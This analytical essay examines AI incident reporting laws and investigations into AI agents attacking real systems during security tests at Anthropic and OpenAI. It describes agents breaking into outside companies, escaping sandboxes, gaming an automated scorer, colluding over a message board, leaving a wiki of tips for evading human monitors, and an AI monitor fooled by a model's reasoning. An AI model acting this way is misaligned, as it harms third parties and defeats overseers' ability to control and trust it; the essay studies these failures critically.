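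Article 73's start date is complicated because the EU postponed part of the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for the listed high-risk uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The amended *Article 113* also delays the rules for classifying those systems as high-risk until then. Article 73 is therefore formally in force before the rules that classify most of the systems it is meant for.

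The word "indirectly" would matter in a dispute like Amazon's. If an AI tool gave an engineer bad advice and the engineer's mistake then caused a serious harm, calling it user error would not by itself take the incident outside the definition. But the provider makes the first judgement, and its duty to report begins once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company that has convinced itself that the cause was "not AI" may never establish either.

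Article 73, as published by the European Commission, also requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. Until it has informed them, the provider may not carry out any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects some evidence from the party with the most to hide, but only until the authorities are informed. Read literally, the rule restricts investigations but not ordinary updates, so a provider might argue that it could still release a new version of the model. Separate rules will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but those are among the rules the EU postponed.

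SB 53 is narrower still, covering four kinds of "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

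The New York law, as amended, uses much the same definitions and the same revenue threshold. Both laws require the developer of the underlying model to report. Kiro was launched with Anthropic's Claude models, so even if the outage had been much worse, Anthropic might have had to report it rather than Amazon. Neither state law has an equivalent of the European limit on altering the system.

High reporting thresholds make practical sense, since regulators could not read a report about every deleted test server. But only small failures are common enough for a statistical comparison. Without reports of them, nobody outside the company can fill in a table like the one comparing engineers with agents, or check Amazon's statement that mistakes were no more common with AI.

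To investigate the December outage, an outsider would need the version of Kiro that the engineer used, the engineer's instructions, the role's permissions, the record of any requests for authorization, and a copy of the environment from before the deletion. The new safeguards may already have changed the permissions, and Kiro deleted the original environment.

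## Anthropic's two explanations of its models' break-ins

Amazon's posts treated a configuration mistake and an AI mistake as mutually exclusive explanations. In July 2026, Anthropic explained a set of break-ins by its Claude models in a similar way. Six weeks later it published a different explanation, along with the experiments behind the change.

### The July explanation

The break-ins happened during security tests called capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to get into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, gave them access.

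Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems ran it. An internal research model broke into another company's application after losing contact with its assigned target.

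Anthropic called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It contrasted them with an incident OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier, in which models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a test environment. Anthropic argued that its own models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of a simulation, and that the most recent one had stopped after realising its target was real.

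The open connection was a cause, since a sealed environment would have kept the models away from real companies. But the claim about the models rested on what they had written while working, and some of that was already evidence against it. The July post reported that Opus 4.7 had kept attacking after recognising that the company was real. According to the same post, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated.

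By August 31, Anthropic was blaming both security and the models' conduct in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also listed several questions it had not answered. In the full analysis, published on September 9, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of Claude's statements alone. It now found that the models had reasoned with bias, reading the evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and had been reckless, pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

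### The same evidence, with and without its history

The Mythos 5 run lasted almost 1,900 actions. Anthropic first used the model's written reasoning to classify how it had interpreted each result. The model described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether another 27% were simulated or real. It clearly labeled only three results, about 1%, as signs of the real internet.

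The researchers then showed each result on its own to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which had not seen the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. The research model, during a stretch when it was testing whether its internet was real, judged 31% of the results to be evidence of a real system, while fresh copies judged 66% to be.

Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs. This doesn't prove bias, because the fresh copies also hadn't been told that there was no internet access. Someone with good reason to think they are in a simulation should be slow to change their mind, especially since these exercises often include realistic details. If a reasoner starts with a 1% probability that the internet is real, and each independent sign is twice as likely with a real internet as with a simulated one, the first sign raises the probability to only 2%,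 but seven raise it to 56% and ten to 91%. It could therefore be reasonable to dismiss the first few signs, but it is much harder to defend dismissing hundreds.

The fresh copies were also answering a direct question, while the original model had commented without being asked. A fairer comparison would give fresh copies the original instructions and the same question, leaving out only the earlier work.

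### Asking the model about its own reasons

In another test, the researchers inserted a question at many points in the transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the upload, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The model became less likely to acknowledge the possibility even as signs accumulated that the internet was real. This supports the charge of bias better than the fresh copies do, because all the answers were about the same run.

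The acknowledgements also rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers framed the question as a private note that no operator would read. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated in 56% of cases, and stopped or narrowed its actions in 7%.

These answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Opus 4.7 said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, a question that strongly suggests its own answer, it conceded every time that it had none.

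The research model also acknowledged at least some bias every time the researchers suggested that it had weighed the evidence unevenly. A model that tends to agree with criticism might acknowledge bias even when the reasoning was sound. When the researchers showed the Mythos 5 transcript to different models and asked about bias, Mythos 5 acknowledged it about 23% of the time and its successor, Mythos 5.1, nearly always. The models were judging the same reasoning, so how often they acknowledge bias depends partly on which model is asked.

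### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Resampling avoids this problem by testing what the model does. Anthropic resampled from edited transcripts, with another Claude model writing made-up responses from the outside world. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it attack less.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without those signs. This is strong evidence against the July explanation, at least for Mythos 5.

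Mythos 5's view of the situation did matter when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. It then never continued the upload by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. Both results are consistent with the model continuing unless it was certain that the target was real. But "might be real" could mean a 5% probability or a 95% one, so the experiment can't show how much risk the model was accepting.

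The same method pointed to a different cause for Opus 4.7: the model had already recognised the company as real but assumed that it had permission. It questioned that assumption in only 1.5% of re-runs. With a record of the company's years in business added, the model still engaged with the company's system in 67% of runs, compared with 69% without the record. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, nearly all of which was only reading, and a firmer instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

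Resampling also undermined the most reassuring part of the July account. The researchers returned the research model to the moment when it had recognised a real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in 5.5% of re-runs, and never stopped when the company name was fictitious. The real name therefore probably contributed to the model's original decision to stop, but the good conduct described in July was an unusual outcome. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the same runs kept failing to stop, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

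Other results favour the operational explanation. When the research model had a permitted way to abandon a broken task, it always took it within four turns of losing its target. Better instructions would also have helped, though not reliably. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope stopped the attack 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns separated the two.

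Anthropic acknowledges that these experiments have limits. The invented responses can't fully reproduce the original environment. Each re-run also starts partway through an attack, so the model may just be continuing what is already in its history. Other AI models classified most of the results, and there were too many for the researchers to check them all by hand.

### Measuring what happens inside the model

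None of this establishes whether Mythos 5 "knew" that the internet was real. The researchers used two tools to look for a mismatch between the model's words and its internal activity. A natural language autoencoder produces a paragraph describing a pattern of activity inside the model. The template lens scores how closely a pattern resembles the one that usually comes before a given word.

At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated. For 44 of them, or 19%, the first tool produced a description that suggested the environment was real. The second tool found patterns associated with words such as "probably" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text.

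Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. The first tool can make things up, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool would give the same description when a model really was in a simulation. The tool sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may only have described the text. The researchers found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

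They also wrote that in practice they trust the written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because they have the most experience interpreting them. That preference is surprising after July. The edited re-runs have problems too, but they don't depend on the model knowing why it acted or reporting it honestly.

### How Mythos 5 compares with other models

Anthropic tested whether the conduct was typical by building simulations in which the models could not complete the task by permitted means. In one, a recreated capture-the-flag exercise, it counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. In another, it counted attempts to escape a sandbox, a sealed area for running software, during ordinary technical work.

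| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the table, did much better than Mythos 5. But in the exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the figures give little support to the suggestion made in July that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Anthropic also states in the post that Mythos 5 was the worst production model in every replication, but the post's chart shows Sonnet 4.6 trying to leave the sandbox more often.

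The percentages don't estimate how often models behave this way in normal use, because another AI model ran each test and tried to provoke bad conduct. In every harmful run, the model under test had also written, correctly this time, that something in its surroundings was fake. A model that behaves badly only in simulations would score high on these tests and do no damage in real use, but the July incidents are a reason to doubt that models can tell simulations from real systems.

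### No single root cause in training

Anthropic then searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, a classifier flagged mild forms of this reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's early attempts and 2.0% of its late ones. If the rewards had consistently encouraged the reasoning, that share should have risen.

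A narrower pattern, seen in some flawed computer tasks that had no proper solution, looks more relevant. Mythos 5 took reckless or dishonest actions in these tasks and excused them on the grounds that the websites were only simulated. The websites were in fact simulated, so the models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. But this pattern also became rarer as training went on.

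The August post had suggested that flawed training tasks were part of the cause. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, a model trained this way attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the production models did. This is good evidence that such tasks can cause such attacks, but it does not show that they caused what Mythos 5 did.

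The most specific finding is about Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on early versions of tasks that teach a model to accept failure when a legitimate obstacle blocks it. Anthropic released the version without this training because employees found it much more usable, though it scored slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake.

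In a later experiment, researchers continued training a half-trained Mythos 5 with a broader set of such tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, was about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released model. This is close to a counterfactual test of the training, but the broader set did not exist when Anthropic made its choice, so the result can't show that the original tasks would have prevented the break-in.

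Biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation for Mythos 5 either. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all had slightly worse average scores for biased reasoning than Mythos 5, yet they took severely harmful actions in 21% to 39% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Something else must have made Mythos 5 more likely to act on such reasoning, and Anthropic says it does not fully understand why the problem was so severe in that model.

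### A wider search finds a fourth incident

The July post's account of the incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs, using AI agents to look for those with internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which was to review the incidents independently, staff noticed a set of runs that the agents had missed. These included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system. It occurred in January 2026, whereas the July post had dated the earliest incidents to April. The model had first tried to abandon its task, which had become impossible, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

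Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Finding all four known cases is a weak test of a search. At the usual 95% confidence level, a search that passes it could still miss up to 53% of such cases, and its designers already knew what these four looked like. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because it also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. With the written reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A search that relies on Claude to read Claude's reasoning could miss other cases in the same way.

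### What UK investigators found in a related case

The best outside evidence comes from a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs there. AISI had connected the tests to the internet on purpose, so an accidental connection can't explain what the model did.

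In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

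This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5. The findings may differ because Anthropic put its line in the latest result, while AISI put its edits in a summary of earlier work. Anthropic's experiment with reminders suggests that the effect of such information weakens within a few turns.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so by the researchers' reasoning the file's likelihood ratio is 1.

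They found similar gaps between words and actions in most of the other models. They also think Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, may behave better partly because it detects that somebody is testing its alignment. If so, lower rates of misconduct in tests like Anthropic's could overstate how much its newer models have improved.

AISI is outside Anthropic, but it also has an interest, because it ran the test and left the internet connected. Blaming the model takes some attention away from that, although AISI also accepts that it needed better isolation and monitoring. The two organisations shared their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, puts more weight on operations, saying in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the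 common factor in the recent incidents at several organisations was a lack of monitoring.

As of early December 2026, METR appears not to have published a report on the break-ins. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, concerns a different document.

### Anthropic's interests in each account

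The July explanation suited Anthropic because it placed the fault in a test environment, which is easier to repair than a model, and made the company look better than a rival that had just disclosed its own incident. In September, Anthropic admitted a defect in a product and withdrew most of that comparison. The September explanation deserves more trust, as admissions against interest generally do. The admission about the two versions of Mythos 5 is especially persuasive because outsiders would have had little chance of discovering that choice.

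But candour also had benefits for Anthropic. The company wants governments and companies to coordinate on the pace of AI development, and the September post gives the difficulty of testing models as one reason to do so. METR was about to examine the transcripts and might have contradicted the July account anyway. The new explanation also attributes the worst conduct to a model that already had better-behaved successors. Readers should be more sceptical of the reassuring claims, such as that newer models have improved and that Anthropic's commercial safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents.

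Outsiders can check some of the evidence. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can repeat the closer reading, though an exact re-run needs the same model without its usual safeguards. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, that someone outside the company had independently identified the package Mythos 5 uploaded. That confirms part of what happened but not why the model did it.

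### Does speed excuse the first explanation?

Anthropic started its review on July 23, found the three incidents the next day, notified its partner and the affected companies on July 27, and published a post on July 30. It says that wanting to disclose quickly limited its first analysis. That is a fair reason for not running weeks of experiments, and the affected companies were better off knowing early. The post included caveats, promised updates and admitted that Mythos 5's conduct fell short.

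The need to publish quickly doesn't explain why the post gave a cause. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB published an outline of events within about two months and left the cause for its final report. Anthropic could similarly have reported the open connection, quoted what the models wrote, and said it had not yet tested whether those statements explained the models' actions. The comparison with OpenAI was even less urgent, since nobody needed it to secure their systems.

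Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* also presented the first explanation as fact, reporting that Mythos 5 had uploaded the package "believing it was part of a simulation". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) lists 16 reports on the Mythos 5 case, most of them news stories about the July disclosure. Of these, only Anthropic's own post refers to the new assessment in its title or opening lines. The database doesn't include every report, but someone who learned about the incident from those news stories could easily have missed the correction.

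## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: how independent was the outside investigation?

Anthropic corrected its own explanation before METR had published anything on Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic had compared those break-ins favorably with OpenAI's incident. Eight days after disclosing that incident, OpenAI let outside investigators into its offices, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI research group. Their report contains findings that embarrass OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover, supplied the evidence, and could remove non-public information before they published.

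### The break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which it did not intend to release, could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a target program and a particular weakness to exploit. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and went public on July 21.

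### How large was the attack?

Hugging Face's records could show what the intruding agents had touched, but not what they had written while doing it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company was working with outside forensic specialists and had informed the police. By the end of July, the company had published far more detail than OpenAI, as the title of Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) suggests.

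OpenAI's full report and the outside investigators' report, which run 37 and 91 pages respectively (Fortune, 2026), both appeared on August 26. OpenAI describes the scale of the attack mainly by the damage it did. Its agents ran code on 41 of the server processes behind Hugging Face's datasets, obtained login secrets and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked one other service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

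*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts the attackers instead. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The research model powered roughly 95% of the agents involved. Both sets of figures can be right, because the damage doesn't depend only on the number of agents. But a reader who saw only the damage figures would not know how many agents had cooperated.

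Hugging Face reported ending the attack by cutting off the intruders on July 13, and the transcripts from OpenAI fit that date. This is good corroboration because the records came from separate companies with different interests. The records do not explain why the attack had already weakened around the start of July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know the reason either. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that they thought OpenAI had probably shut down those test runs without realising what the agents were doing, in which case Hugging Face's defenders had some luck.

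### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

The reports differ more on motive. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. It says agents inferred that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get away with cheating.

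Their best evidence is that the agents already had the answers. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a hidden piece of data, and within hours of setting up the message board the agents could generate this data for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the data. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible to solve as instructed. So they had little reason to steal answers and a strong reason to study the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

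This conclusion relies less on the agents' own explanations than Anthropic's first account of its break-ins did, because it also rests on what the agents could already do. But it doesn't rule out OpenAI's version. On July 8, agents were asking each other for public material about the test exercises on Hugging Face, and their purpose may have changed over the next three days. The hundreds of agents may also have had different aims.

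The difference matters for prevention. If the agents were after solutions, keeping solutions off the internet would help. If they were trying to satisfy a scorer they had misunderstood, removing impossible tasks or telling the agents how the scoring works would help more. Kahn calls the attack part of "an elaborate cover up", which is fair as long as readers know whom the agents were trying to fool. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wrote about disguising their work were always trying to fool the automated scorer, never people.

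A counterfactual test could separate the two motives. Researchers would run the research model on the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the environment, tell half the agents that the scorer checks only the answer, and count how many in each group look for Hugging Face's data. If the attacks almost disappeared among the agents told this, the scoring explanation would be much stronger. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test because they had no access to the model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

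### The terms of the investigation

| Term | Arrangement | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time on site | Two days planned, six in the end | Too little to read most of the evidence |
| Dates | June 26 to July 13 | Excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance | Excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response and the models' training |
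| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board | The investigators could request data but not search for it themselves |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model | No re-runs of the main attacker |
| Money | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | About $400,000 worth of use in six days |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Readers cannot check everything the investigators saw |

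Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objected in a letter to OpenAI that the investigators got data on only one week. The official period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven, so the complaint is right about the evidence.

The excluded questions were often about OpenAI itself. OpenAI reported that agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. OpenAI deserves some trust on these points because they count against it. But Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to judge OpenAI's response, even to events within the dates their investigation covered, or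 to confirm what OpenAI wrote in its report.

OpenAI also asked for one of the seven questions, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' conduct. Wijk and colleagues found that it had. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks tended to search widely for ways to cheat. This finding is useful and probably correct. But the investigators could not ask whether training had contributed too. One researcher mentioned that the agents had sometimes been trained to collaborate with other agents, which might explain why they took instructions from each other so readily, but following this up was out of scope. A company that can influence which questions are asked can bias an explanation towards one cause even if every answer is true.

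The investigators inside OpenAI had also agreed not to examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. Within two weeks of the report, outsiders had found part of an answer. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, traced more than 15,000 edits on a nearly abandoned programming wiki to AI agents that were trading tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The Nightingale researchers had no special access, but they worked from public pages and could publish what they found.

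### Checking what OpenAI handed over

OpenAI chose which transcripts to share. It found the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues pointed out the gaps, and on their third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of which were already in the first set.

The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts had gaps, so the collection covered only a bit over 90% of the activity. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of its worst-behaved agents, the investigators would have found messages that they couldn't match to any agent in the collection. However, the copy of the board also came from OpenAI, and the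 check can't detect agents that communicated only in other ways.

The agents had altered part of the record, apparently as small experiments, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed other changes.

### One of the attackers helped to read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at two million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about two billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish them. So the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

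The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while making a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

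Wijk and colleagues disclose all this and add that they could not rule out deliberate deception by the model. They checked what they could by hand. Still, nobody had measured how often this method gives the right answer on incidents whose causes are already known, so it lacks foundational validity in PCAST's sense. This matters more for judgements about how agents reasoned than for simple facts, such as when an agent first posted a message. It would help to have another company's model read a random sample of the transcripts, without seeing the first analysis, and to count the disagreements. Both models could still make the same mistake because of shared training or habits, but the second would not be reading about copies of itself.

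### No fee, but a reason to stay on good terms

METR took no payment for the work, in line with its usual policy. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI raised METR's rate limit tenfold between the first and third visits. Unlike a consultant's fee, this free use went into the investigation, but it made the investigators depend on OpenAI for their main tool as well as for the evidence.

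METR's larger interest is probably in future access. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their "substantive claims and conclusions".

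Few investigators admit this. The admission makes it easier to believe that they are trying to be honest, but readers still can't tell which sentences would have been different. The admission is about drafting, where an investigator can soften a finding without writing anything false, by moving it, shortening it or changing its tone. OpenAI gave feedback on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

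A reader can allow for this by trusting the report's criticism more than its praise. Wijk and colleagues call OpenAI "very forthcoming" and the investigation a strong precedent. Suppose they would write this 95% of the time if OpenAI had been fully open and 70% of the time if it had been only partly open. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.36, which raises a 50% probability of full openness to 58%. The finding that 700 agents joined the attack deserves much more trust, because an investigator who wanted to please OpenAI would have had no reason to exaggerate it.

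The redactions need similar care. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI let them quote 30 publicly, so they paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used, which readers would need to judge whether training contributed to the incident.

Wijk and colleagues state at the top of the report that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This helps because readers need to trust only the investigators' judgement of what was important, instead of wondering about everything OpenAI might have silently deleted. But the investigators had a reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI.

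### What critics objected to, and the reply

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the terms to a plane crash investigation. Kahn reports him saying that the public would be furious if a manufacturer restricted the scope this way. Nolan reports that he also said it was as if someone had already destroyed the wreckage and given investigators days to read thousands of pages of logs, and that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. The wreckage comparison is somewhat unfair, since most of the logs survived and OpenAI says it encrypted the research model rather than deleting it.

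David Krueger, who studies AI at the University of Montreal, objected to the relationship more than to the terms. He told Nolan that groups like METR must weigh how much scrutiny they can apply without losing access, and that dozens of people with no such ties should have had as long as they needed to investigate. METR's footnote largely supports him. Other critics were harsher online. They argued that OpenAI could get credit for an independent investigation without submitting to one, and that nobody should call a report "independent" if the company could redact it.

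There is some evidence that OpenAI used the report in this way. Representative Greg Casar had asked the company for its logs. According to a follow-up letter from his office, OpenAI replied on August 31 by referring him to METR and Redwood's assessment and other published material, but did not include the logs. He called the reply insufficient. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators sent separate inquiries.

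The reply to the critics is that limited access at an early stage is better than none. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to make this much detail public. It invited the investigators back twice to fix problems they had raised, and nine of its researchers spoke to them in some depth while the events were fresh. Without the visits, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the motive. The critics also knew the terms they objected to because Wijk and colleagues published them.

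I think the reply is right about the seven questions the report answers. It fails when someone cites the report on a question the investigators could not ask, such as whether OpenAI responded properly. The report provides almost no evidence on those questions (a likelihood ratio of about 1), because it would have left them out whatever the truth was. The investigators' report and OpenAI's own report also don't confirm each other, though they can appear to because they were published on the same day. OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work for its report, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published.

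### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

On July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a description of what an investigation of this kind should cover. Six of the seven agreed questions closely resemble ones METR had proposed, and OpenAI added the other. The agreed questions omit three of METR's topics: whether the conduct was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

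METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review the work, and they would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had by then recorded 44 cases of leading companies' agents working against what their users wanted, escaping from tests or making up results.

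Running the models matters most for establishing a cause. Anthropic had to withdraw part of its July explanation after it edited the evidence its models saw and reran them. Nobody has published a similar test of the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The proposal has drawbacks. Training data is commercially valuable, and running a model that has attacked a real company requires a more secure environment than the one it escaped from. METR is also an interested party because it would be an obvious candidate to do the work, which is a reason to ask for several qualified investigators rather than one.

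A voluntary scheme would also leave the problem in METR's footnote unsolved. Investigators worry about discouraging invitations only because companies are free not to invite them. Kahn wants a regulator that can compel companies to cooperate and hand over evidence, and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts have similarly called for a new federal investigative agency. Like the NTSB's party system, OpenAI's arrangement left the analysis to outsiders, but OpenAI limited what they could analyse and publish.

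Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, within 15 days in most cases and within two days for the most severe. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when it had arrived. A confidential report may help a regulator, but it doesn't let anyone else compare the company's explanation with the evidence.

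### Investigators who stay

Companies changed their terms for outside reviewers during the autumn. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

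Permanent access deals with several weaknesses of the August investigation. Evaluators who are already inside when something goes wrong don't have to negotiate entry, learn the company's systems in two days, or guess which records to request. But permanent access could make other problems worse, because an evaluator who works beside a company's staff for months may come to see events as they do, and has more to lose if the arrangement ends. Having four organisations inside OpenAI should help a little, because if their scopes overlap, one that softened its findings would risk being contradicted by another.

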